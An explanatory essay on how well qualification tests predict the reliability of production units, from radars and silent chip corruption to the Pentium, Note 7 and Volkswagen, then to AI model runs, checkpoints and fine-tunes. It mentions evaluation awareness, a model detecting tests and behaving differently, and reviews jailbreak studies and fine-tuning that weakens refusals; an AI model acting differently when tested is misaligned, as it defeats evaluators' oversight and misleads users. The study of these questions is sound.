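In nearly all of these comparisons, the environment, users, maintenance crews, rules for counting failures and the units themselves differed between the test and the later figure. A gap between 250 and 48 hours is the combined effect of all five changes, and the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed. The gap is evidence that a test result is a poor forecast of hours in service, which is what a planner buying spare parts needs to know, but it is almost no evidence that production units are worse than tested ones.

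To find out whether the units were responsible, engineers would need to put ordinary production Doppler radars through the original test and follow the originally tested radars into service. If the production radars also reached 250 hours in the test chamber, they would be as reliable as the radars that qualified, and the problem would lie in the conditions or in how failures were counted. If they reached only 60 hours, the problem would lie mostly in the factory.

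Teledyne wrote to Jones and Pearson that its formal tests of the F-15's transponder, including four and a half years of production tests under MIL-STD-781, consistently showed a mean time between failures (MTBF) above 1,200 hours. The transponder's MTBF in the field was about 500 hours. If Teledyne was right, production units stayed good, and something other than the factory explains the gap. But Teledyne counted only failures it considered relevant, and the Air Force's laboratory figures were 762 and 662 hours, so even the laboratory results depend on who counted the failures.

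Records for individual units would help further, because a fleet average doesn't show whether units differ. Suppose 100 radars each run for 480 hours, with an average of 10 failures per radar. If all the radars are equally good, chance alone will give nearly three-quarters of them between 7 and 13 failures. If 20 of them have bad wiring and fail four times as often as the rest, those 20 will average 25 failures and the other 80 about 6. The fleet's MTBF is 48 hours in both cases, but a list of failures by serial number would make the difference obvious.

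The National Research Council recommended keeping such histories for every item in an operational test, with its operating times, activities and failures. It suggested random-effects models to measure how much the items differ and regression to measure the effect of conditions. A simple model that combines the two is

log λ = *a* + *b* + *L* + *U*

where λ is a unit's failure rate, *a* is a baseline, *b* is the effect of the conditions in which the unit runs, *L* is a deviation shared by its whole lot, and *U* is the unit's own deviation. The model treats *L* and *U* as random draws, and estimates how widely each varies. These two spreads play the same role as the variation between and within lots in the calculations on production lots. A large effect *b* with small spreads would mean that service is harsh and the units are alike. Large spreads would mean that the tested units could not have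 represented the rest.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on how the units are distributed. If the Air Force sends all of one lot to Germany and all of another to Arizona, no model can separate the effect of a bad lot from that of a demanding base. Each lot has to go to several bases, or units have to move between them. Every base must also use the same counting rules, or *b* will partly reflect differences in how maintenance crews count failures.

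The services have often lacked the data needed for this comparison. In a later review of six types of fighter aircraft, GAO found that the services kept no data for measuring the benefits of better reliability and maintainability. In 2015 the panel asked the Pentagon to build a shared database of results from developmental tests, operational tests and service, with details of manufacturing methods, suppliers and design changes. Analysts would be able to use it to estimate the gap for each kind of system and see whether it widened after a change in production. Staffing may now be another obstacle. According to the website Legis1, GAO reported in June 2026 that workforce cuts had limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing across the 173 programmes on its list.

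## Faults that qualification missed in mass-produced goods

Companies that run large data centres can make the comparison that the armed services mostly could not. They own hundreds of thousands of processors that ought to be identical, keep a record of each, and can run the same calculation on any of them. If one processor gives a different answer from the rest, the fault is probably in that unit. Since 2021 several companies have published their findings, which are the strongest evidence so far on faulty units that passed their factory tests.

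A modern processor contains several cores, each of which carries out instructions on its own. A defective core can return a wrong answer without any error signal, so the program finishes normally and passes on the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Most software is written on the assumption that a broken core will stop, so that the program crashes and somebody replaces the machine. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, from 2021, describes a processor that gave the whole-number part of 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156. Software that used this calculation to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out of a database.

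*SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google system for testing processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a given design, from electrical defects, which affect only one or several chips. These correspond roughly to design faults and manufacturing defects, except that an electrical defect may also develop later through wear. The fleet studies mostly concern electrical defects.

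### How many processors compute wrongly

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. One of these cores encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when decrypting it, while any other core turned the same data into gibberish. An engineer who tested the defective core by encrypting and decrypting a file on it would have found nothing wrong.

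Meta's first paper reported a similar order of magnitude, with hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that neither company published an exact rate, perhaps for business reasons. The study covers more than a million processors in 28 of Alibaba Cloud's data centres. Over 32 months, Alibaba ran 633 test programs supplied by the chip manufacturer. Most of the programs each tested a single processor feature, such as the cache or floating-point arithmetic. The manufacturer confirmed every fault counted. The study found 3.61 defective processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800.

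The rate varied widely around that average, from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, a factor of more than 100. Newer designs were no better than older ones, and a buyer could have learned little about one design from the results for another.

Google published more detailed figures in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that about 5,000 chips per million pass the manufacturer's tests and later turn out to be defective, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because their tests can't cover everything a chip does. The platforms are hard to compare because the older ones have had more time to fail.

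Such rates are far too low for a qualification test to detect reliably. If 1,000 chips per million are defective, a JEDEC sample of 231 contains no defective chip 79 percent of the time, so it would usually pass even a perfect test. Screening has to catch defects this rare, and the fleet results mainly show how many it misses.

One reason tests miss these faults is that they are too short. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. Google ran many tests on processors it already knew to be silently defective, and the median error rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,220 hours. If errors came at a constant rate, a ten-minute test would catch a chip with that error rate about once in 7,300 tries, and a full day's test about once in 50. The test would have to run for five months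 to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Some chips fail far more often than the median, and a test aimed at the faulty circuit works much faster, but the manufacturer doesn't know in advance which circuit is faulty.

### Heat, workload and the order of the tests

Wang and colleagues studied 27 of Alibaba's faulty processors in detail. In about half of the combinations of processor and failing test program, errors occurred more than once a minute. In others, they occurred less than once an hour. These rates are much higher than Google's median, probably because Alibaba measured only programs that had already failed on the same processor, while Google averaged over many tests unrelated to the defect.

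Temperature strongly affected how often errors occurred, even within the range that the manufacturer allows. On six of the 27 processors, the error frequency rose exponentially as the core got hotter. One processor, which idled at about 45 °C, failed a particular program only above 59 °C. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors.

Heat explained some results that had looked baffling at first. One processor failed a test only if another test had run first and heated it. In another case, errors became rarer after Alibaba updated its test software, although nobody had changed the tests. The new version was more efficient and kept the processor cooler, so the drop in errors did not mean that the processor had improved.

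Errors also became more frequent under a heavier workload, even when the engineers kept the temperature nearly constant. Programs that seldom used a defective instruction often ran correctly. On one processor, seven test programs used the same defective instruction, but only two failed.

In one production environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues propose giving more time to the programs that have found faults before. This seems sensible for chip designs that Alibaba already knows, but it is riskier for a new design, which may fail in a way that only one of the programs given less time would detect.

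The errors can be hard to notice. For 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9 percent of the errors changed the result by less than 0.02 percent. For 32-bit integers, 40 percent of the errors were larger than the correct value. Software that rejects implausible results would catch many of the integer errors and almost none of the floating-point ones.

### Chips for training AI models

AI accelerators, which include graphics processors (GPUs), do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. They seem no less prone to silent corruption than ordinary processors. Meta (2025) reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, which it attributes to denser circuits, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bits flipped by causes such as cosmic rays. When Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, known defective accelerators gave a median of one wrong output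 per 1,090 hours of checking, close to Google's figure for ordinary processors.

If one accelerator in a thousand is defective, a company that trains a model on 16,000 of them can expect about 16 defective ones over the life of the hardware, while a user with eight has less than a 1 percent chance of owning one. The same defect rate can therefore disrupt the company's work every few weeks without most small users ever noticing it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed and traced.

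Ma and colleagues studied the effects of unnoticed errors using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine, trained identical models on both, and fixed the order of every operation. Any two healthy machines then gave exactly the same results, so every difference could be attributed to the defect.

Error rates varied widely across the 15 machines. On the worst, about 3 percent of the values from one part of the model were wrong. On another, the only errors were in a different part, at a rate of about one value in 135 trillion. Three machines made no errors in this experiment, but in a second experiment with a deeper model, the same three produced slightly wrong gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust a model's weights. So a machine known to be defective can pass one test, even a realistic one that trains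 a language model, and fail a slightly different one.

On most machines, the errors in the gradients never exceeded about 5 percent of the gradients' size, and the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data, stayed close to normal. But the weights gradually drifted from those of the healthy model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the weights completely.

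*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, analysed 23 of the company's defective GPUs. Engineers found 13 after something went wrong in a training job, and 10 in stress tests that used real training workloads. In ByteDance's experience, synthetic tests, such as repeatedly multiplying large matrices, miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. One GPU gave wrong results only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Temperature readings, clock speeds and memory error counts were no different from those of healthy GPUs.

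In one case, engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several others, each time at a different step. A software bug would normally have caused a failure at the same point every time. ByteDance now replays the job that went wrong, with the same data, on different groups of GPUs and compares the results bit by bit. Even then, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100 percent for some GPUs to one in 100 million for others. Adding instrumentation to monitor the calculation made the errors on two GPUs rarer, presumably because it changed the timing.

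### When the defects came to light

The fleets disagree sharply about how many defective chips testing catches before they go into use:

| Fleet | What the operator counted | Found before use | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba processors (Wang and colleagues) | Processors that failed a scheduled test | 90% | 10% |
| One Google server platform (Mitra and colleagues) | Machines with a defective chip, found by any method | 12% | 88% |
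| ByteDance GPUs (Zheng and colleagues) | GPUs confirmed to corrupt data silently | 25% | 75% |

Alibaba's 90 percent is probably too high. It leaves out faulty processors that no scheduled test caught, and Wang and colleagues say that silent corruption affected Alibaba's services despite the testing. It also includes faults found when engineers reinstalled a machine's system before putting it into production, which make up 64 percent of the total. Alibaba began these tests in January 2021 on a fleet that it had been building since 2017, so some of the faulty processors may already have spent years in service.

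Google counted defective machines found by any method, including those with chips that crashed instead of corrupting data. A few days of testing before use caught 12 percent of the defective machines, and later tests caught another 29 percent. Monitoring for suspicious events, such as unusual patterns of crashes, caught 49 percent. Checks that programmers had built into important services caught the remaining 10 percent. Each method could catch only what the earlier ones had missed, so the shares can't be used to rank the methods. But the tests caught only 41 percent in total, so a company relying on them alone would have missed more than half of the defective machines on that platform.

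Meta's experience also supports using several test methods. According to Meta (2022), a server or processor typically gets a few hours of testing at the vendor and at most a couple of days at the company that assembles the system. Meta then tests its machines throughout their working lives. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) compares two of its methods, one that tests machines while they are out of service and one that runs very short tests alongside normal work. The short tests would find 70 percent of corruptions within 15 days, and only the out-of-service tests could find the rest, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*. Meta has since added software that looks for telltale patterns in programs' errors without running any tests, and says this software outperforms the test-based methods by 41 percent.

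A fault discovered late may have been present from the start. Zheng and colleagues report that 40 percent of ByteDance's cases surfaced around one year after deployment, and infer that the GPUs had gradually deteriorated. Some evidence supports this. Error rates usually rose once a GPU had begun to fail, and the vendor suspected a slow change in electrical resistance. But a GPU that fails once in 100 million replays could easily have been defective from its first day without anyone noticing. The sample is also small, and the dates of discovery depend partly on when ByteDance ran its stress tests.

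Chips that failed a test they had once passed are better evidence of deterioration. Google sent fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips back to their vendors for detailed analysis, choosing those that looked most informative. About 29 percent of the returned chips failed the vendor's earlier tests. Another 28 percent had defects that those tests had never covered, and vendors had written new tests for about two-thirds of these. For 36 percent, the vendor couldn't reproduce any fault. Similarly, 30 percent of discarded vacuum tubes met their specifications on Cornell's test bench. The remaining 7 percent of the chips were damaged in transit.

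A better factory test could in principle catch a chip that was defective when it left the factory. If the chip was sound then and failed later, only testing in service, or burn-in severe enough to cause the failure early, could have caught it. Some of the machines that Ma and colleagues studied had passed the cloud provider's checks and began to fail only after a period of training, so both kinds of chip exist.

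### The Galaxy Note 7: two suppliers, two defects

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016 and announced a recall two weeks later because some had caught fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall notice of September 15 covered about one million phones, for which Samsung had received 92 reports of overheating batteries. That is about one phone in 11,000 after less than four weeks on sale. At that rate, a test of 1,000 phones over the same period would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of finding such a failure.

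Samsung traced the fires to batteries from one supplier and shipped replacement phones with batteries from another. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and in October Samsung stopped making the phone.

In January 2017 the company published the results of its investigation. Its engineers had tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and outside laboratories had also examined the batteries. In a phone battery, a thin film separates the positive and negative electrodes. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and can burn. In the first supplier's batteries, the pouch left too little room at one corner, which bent the negative electrode. In the second supplier's, welding had left sharp burrs on the positive electrode that could pierce the insulation, and some batteries lacked a piece of insulating tape.

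The cramped pouch was part of the battery's design, so every unit had the fault, but only a tiny share of the phones caught fire. A short circuit also required small variations in assembly and probably some use. Design faults like this are as hard to find with a few samples as manufacturing defects are, so engineers can't always use the distinction between the two to decide how many units to test.

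Samsung was right in its first diagnosis that the first supplier's batteries had a defect the second supplier's did not share. But checking the second battery for that defect did not test its welds, and Samsung had only weeks to requalify the phone with it. After the investigation, Samsung introduced an eight-part battery check, which includes X-raying batteries and taking some apart. Those steps would reveal bent electrodes and missing tape, but might not reveal a different kind of defect.

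### The Pentium: an error in every chip

Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, got certain divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Every chip of the early versions had the same fault. Intel's testers and Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, discovered it independently in mid-1994. Nicely's calculations with prime numbers had not matched his earlier results.

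The chip worked out a quotient two binary digits at a time. At each step, it used the leading digits of the divisor and the remainder to look up the next part of the answer in a table. Of the 1,066 table cells that should have been filled, five contained 0 instead of 2. Most divisions never used those five cells. In a white paper of November 1994, Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would give an inaccurate result.

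Testing more chips would not have helped. If Intel had run the same million divisions on 10,000 chips, it would have done ten billion divisions but only a million different ones, with about one chance in 9,000 of finding the error. Comparing chips with one another, which works well for electrical defects, would also have failed because every chip gave the same wrong answer.

Intel could have found the Pentium's division error by testing a single chip with the right inputs. By the same rule that sets the size of a zero-failure test, 27 billion random divisions give a 95 percent chance of hitting the error at least once. A Pentium needed about 39 clock cycles for its most precise kind of division, so it could do that many in roughly five hours. An engineer would also have needed correct answers from another source for comparison, which might have stretched the work to days. The test would still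 have been cheap, and Intel would have learned more from it than from running a fixed set of problems on any number of chips.

Intel and one of its largest customers disagreed about how often the fault would affect users. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which stopped shipping its Pentium computers in December 1994, said that a heavy user could encounter it once in 24 days. The estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000. Intel assumed random numbers and a modest number of divisions per day, while IBM assumed millions of divisions and numbers more likely to trigger the error. Both companies also had a commercial interest in the question, since IBM had its own processor to sell and Intel wanted to avoid a recall. A week after IBM stopped shipments, Intel agreed to replace the chips and set aside $475 million for the cost.

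Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a circuit always calculates correctly, since double-precision arithmetic has about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of leading digits. After 1994, chip designers made much more use of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit gives the right answer for every input. The proof covers only the design, so the manufacturer still has to test each chip for electrical defects.

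### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

American regulators measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, but in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that recognised the test. The notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

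Regulators could not have found this fault by testing more cars in the laboratory, because all 482,000 would have passed. European checks on conformity of production would have missed it too, because the approved type ran the same software as the production cars.

In a study published in 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

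A car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory without recognising the test, because hills, hard acceleration and cold weather can all raise emissions. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled some of the cars for a software update. California's Air Resources Board then put an updated car back on the laboratory rollers and repeated one part of the standard schedule many times, past the point where the official test would have ended. Emissions rose even though the car was still driving at the speeds of the official test, and neither hills nor weather could explain a change inside the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

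According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 guilty plea, some cars had begun to suffer exhaust system failures around 2012. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on parts that were not meant to run that way for long. They then made the software better at recognising a test by using the steering wheel angle. The engineers believed that the car could not sustain the fully clean setting, which regulators had measured, in normal use.

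The fault was hidden deliberately in this case, but testers face the same problem whenever a product can detect the difference between test and use and behaves differently as a result, even if nobody intended it to. AI researchers face a version of this problem when a model detects that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

### Rates from fleets, mechanisms from cases

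The data-centre operators can calculate a defect rate because they know how many chips they own, but the result depends on how they test. Google's count of silently defective chips would rise if it wrote better tests, and Alibaba's would fall if it ran the same tests on cooler machines. Each rate also applies only to that operator's mix of chips. Even within Alibaba's fleet, the defect rates of the best and worst designs differed by a factor of more than 100.

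The Note 7, the Pentium and the Volkswagen diesels are famous because something failed. We can't use these three cases to estimate how often such faults occur, because nobody kept a matching list of phones, processors and cars that passed their tests and then gave no trouble. But one example is enough to refute a general claim, and the Volkswagen case shows that a product can be unsound even if every unit passed.

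Estimating how common a fault is requires a sample of products that were not chosen because they had failed. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel models and published the results in April 2016. On the road, they emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The department found no test-recognising software like Volkswagen's in any other manufacturer's cars, though its investigators could have missed a better-hidden version. Even if all 37 models were clean, by the zero-failure rule that result would be compatible with such software in up to about 8 percent of models. Still, the survey suggests that most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions came from tests that were too gentle, and that test-recognising software was a rarer problem.

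## Whether AI models have production units, and what retraining changes

An AI language model has no production unit as obvious as a single phone, chip or car. Its developer trains it, saves the result as a file, and runs copies of the file on many machines, which together may answer millions of requests a day. To work out what we can infer about production units from an evaluation before release, we have to decide what counts as a unit, and there are at least five candidates.

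A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text. A developer can use the same recipe, meaning the data, the model's design and the training settings, for more than one run. Each run produces checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights. Engineers often convert a checkpoint into a new build before using it, for example by quantization, which lowers the precision of the weights to save memory and time. A provider then loads a build into an endpoint, a running service with its own software and settings. The smallest candidate for a production unit is the single request, meaning one prompt and its answer.

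People use a model's name for all of these, so it is easy to test one and make a claim about another.

### Copies without manufacturing variation

A computer can copy a checkpoint exactly and confirm that every bit matches, whereas no factory can make two identical transistors. If a developer evaluates one copy, the result therefore holds for every other copy that runs with the same software, precision and settings. The data-centre studies found that a defective chip can still corrupt the calculation, but the same file will work properly on a chip without the defect.

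Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same request. To produce each piece of text, the model calculates a probability for every possibility, and the software usually draws one at random. Answers can therefore differ whether the requests go to one copy or to two, so sending 1,000 requests to one copy is as informative as sending one request to each of 1,000 copies.

Exact copies of a model all have the same faults, much as every early Pentium gave the same wrong quotient. Suppose a model misreads the dates on the 1 percent of invoices that come from one particular supplier, and 10,000 companies run copies of it. Over a year, the companies will have about as many errors as if each one's software failed on a random 1 percent of invoices, but the errors will all come on the days when that supplier sends its bills.

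Shared faults also make a standard engineering precaution, running three units and taking a majority vote, ineffective. If each unit fails independently on 1 percent of tasks, two or more fail together about once in 3,400 tasks. Three copies of one checkpoint, set to always give the most probable answer, all fail on the same 1 percent, so voting does not lower the failure rate. However, a developer who finds the fault can replace every copy at once, which no car manufacturer can do, although the corrected checkpoint is a new product that needs its own test.

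The lessons from hardware carry over differently at each level:

| Level | What varies | Lessons that carry over | Lessons that fail, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Starting weights, order of the data, tiny rounding differences | One lot says little about the next, so a claim about a recipe needs several runs | Sampling dozens of lots, because each large run costs too much |
| Checkpoint | Nothing, between exact copies | Every unit has the design's faults, and a change calls for requalification | Larger samples and burn-in, because the copies are identical and do not age |
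| Converted or quantized build | Precision and file format | A process change can alter the product, so each build needs its own test | Sampling many units of one build, because these are exact copies too |
| Endpoint | Software, settings, hardware and choice of build | Control charts and repeated checks on production, because the provider can change the service at any time | Taking a unit apart to find the cause of a failure, because most customers see only its answers |
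| Single request | The prompt and the random draw | The zero-failure formula, if the test requests are a random sample of real ones | Failure rates per hour, because failures depend on what users ask and not on how long the model has run |

A training run resembles a production lot in which all the units are identical. Any equivalent of lot-to-lot variation must therefore arise between runs, and researchers can measure it by repeating the same training recipe several times.

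### Equal scores, different behaviour

To repeat a training run, researchers usually change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so ideally it would not affect the result.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that retraining can matter a great deal. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may have learned different ways of getting the right answer, and the standard test can't distinguish them.

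Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. One skin-lesion classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with a new seed would not have helped, because the marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images. In that respect the fault is close to a design fault. With underspecification, the data allow more than one shortcut and the seed determines which one the model learns, so the defect appears in only some runs.

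D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times. On ImageNet, the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test images, it was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary images hardly predicted its score on the degraded ones. The researchers also took a second classifier, already trained on a far larger collection of images, and fine-tuned it thirty times on ImageNet. It was more accurate on every test, but the standard deviation was still 0.1 points on the ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

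An engineer who ran only the standard test would have thought all fifty ResNets interchangeable.

The same pattern appeared in models meant for clinics. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from ten skin-condition models is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the extra variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one type. D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

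They also trained BERT, a language model that many products were then built on, five times, and fine-tuned each result twenty times. The 100 models resolved pronouns with between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accuracy. The researchers then measured how far each model relied on gender stereotypes by correlating its choices with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy was almost no help in predicting where in that range it would fall.

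Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended this to 25 training runs of a smaller BERT. They distinguish the artifact, the particular model tested, from the procedure that produced it. Most published claims are about procedures, but the evidence usually comes from a single artifact. On a similar pronoun test, accuracy was 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2, but the correlation with occupational statistics, the measure of bias, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the run. Someone who trained BERT only once could therefore have found either almost no bias of this kind or a strong one.

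Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate how much such results prove. The performance of a procedure is the average over its runs,

θ = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*s*),

where *L*(*s*) is the score of the run with seed *s* and *n* is the number of runs. To find the uncertainty in θ, they draw 25 runs at random from the 25, allowing repeats, and draw test questions in the same way. They recalculate the average and repeat the process 1,000 times.

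Their own comparison of two methods for reducing bias shows why the analysis must allow for the choice of both runs and occupations. Training from scratch on altered text gave a correlation 0.064 lower than continuing to train existing models on it. If they had allowed only for the choice of runs, they would have put the probability of such a result arising by chance at 0.5 percent, which most researchers would accept as proof. Also allowing for the choice of the 60 occupations raised it to 13 percent. The study therefore had enough runs, at 25, to represent the procedure but too few occupations to represent the bias.

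### Repeating runs of newer language models

The models in current use predict text from left to right, unlike BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of such models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but two runs agreed on individual questions at a level of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with that level of agreement would choose the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

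Two of the 50 runs, both among the ten runs of the largest model, were clear outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in the training loss. A developer who monitors the loss would probably notice such a spike and could go back to an earlier checkpoint, so screening can deal with this kind of defect. Disagreement on individual questions does not show up as a spike in the loss.

van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds in measures of gender bias, but suspected that small, poor-quality tests caused much of the variation. That objection applies to the earlier BERT results too, at least in part. Two runs may really differ on 60 test occupations and yet be about equally biased over all occupations.

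The source of the randomness seems to make little difference. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports groups of five training runs of a model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give about 0.0105. With five runs per group these figures are rough, but they suggest that any small disturbance is enough to send training down a different path, and that a second one adds little.

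### Refusals in 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to refuse harmful requests, which none of the experiments above included. The researchers started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, which another group had trained on 25 different data recipes with three seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs with different seeds, producing 150 models. Each of these then answered 3,212 prompts designed to get around its refusals.

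Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers per prompt and calculated how often each model failed to refuse, because a single answer would have been a poor measure. They cite work by Larsen in which the random draw and its settings changed whether a model refused on about a quarter of prompts. Since 20 answers still give only an estimate, the results of even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, the researchers divided each correlation by √(*q*₁*q*₂), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ measure how consistent each model's results are between one half of its answers and the other.

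| What the two models share | Correlation of their failures to refuse |
|---|---|
| The same training run, with different seeds for the safety training | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Repeating the original training changed which prompts a model failed on nearly as much as switching to different data did. Models from separate runs still shared many weaknesses, since 0.779 is far from zero. A user who runs two separately trained models side by side would therefore get some protection against both failing together, but much less than if their failures were independent. All 150 models had the same safety training, which may have made them more alike than two companies' models would be.

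Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice with its original seed. The results correlated at 0.844 with one another and with the original, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. So a developer who lost the model file could not make the same model again from the recipe and the seed.

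How often a model failed depended more on the recipe. The choice of data accounted for 49 percent of the variation in average failure rate between models, the training run for 32 percent and the seed of the safety training for 19 percent, though all three figures are uncertain. Among models with the same data, about 63 percent of the variation was between training runs. With ρ = 0.63 in the formula for effective sample size, ten safety-trained versions of one run count as only about 1.5 independent models. A developer who repeats only the cheap last stage, safety training, therefore learns little about the recipe as a whole.

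Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong result 23 percent of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. A single model was typically 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's average, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. With three separate runs, that gap fell to 2.0 points.

The automatic judge in this study often failed to recognise refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53 percent, whereas a check against human labels suggested 28 percent. If it made the same mistakes on similar answers, it would have exaggerated the similarity of models from the same run. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, models from the same run were still more alike, by 0.16 (interval 0.04 to 0.29), compared with 0.20 by the judge's labels on the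 same answers. The main finding probably holds, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Thousands of fine-tuned versions may then carry the name of a model that passed a safety evaluation. In hardware terms, this is a process change followed by a decision about whether the old qualification still applies. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that any loss of safety is in the fine-tuned checkpoint, not in the original model, so the company that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find it.

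The loss can occur even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and tested the resulting models with 440 unsafe instructions. In every case the fine-tuned models complied more often than the parent.

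The seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, a model carried out 73 percent of unsafe instructions with one seed and 82 percent with another. Part of that difference comes from the random draw of answers, not from training. Even so, a company that fine-tuned and tested only once could mistake a difference this large for the effect of a safety measure.

Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written answers in the data with the model's own. Fine-tuning on these did much less damage, and for one dataset the first pass made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from the new content, and only a little from the fine-tuning process itself.

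A year later, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian group, reported more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four settings each, and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the smallest model was more harmful on average, both models with 8 billion weights were about where they had started, and one was safer than before. The final versions were generally the best at the new task, so a company would most likely use them.

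Some apparent losses of safety were caused by a decline in the model's language ability. A model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge rated many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request. Conclusions also depended on the benchmark and on whether the judge checked for refusals or for harmful content.

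Results for other models vary just as much. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes a remedy for the problem and covers five model families and four tasks. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares medical models with their parent models in Japanese conversations. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also compares medical models with their parent models, but as models that might direct a care robot.

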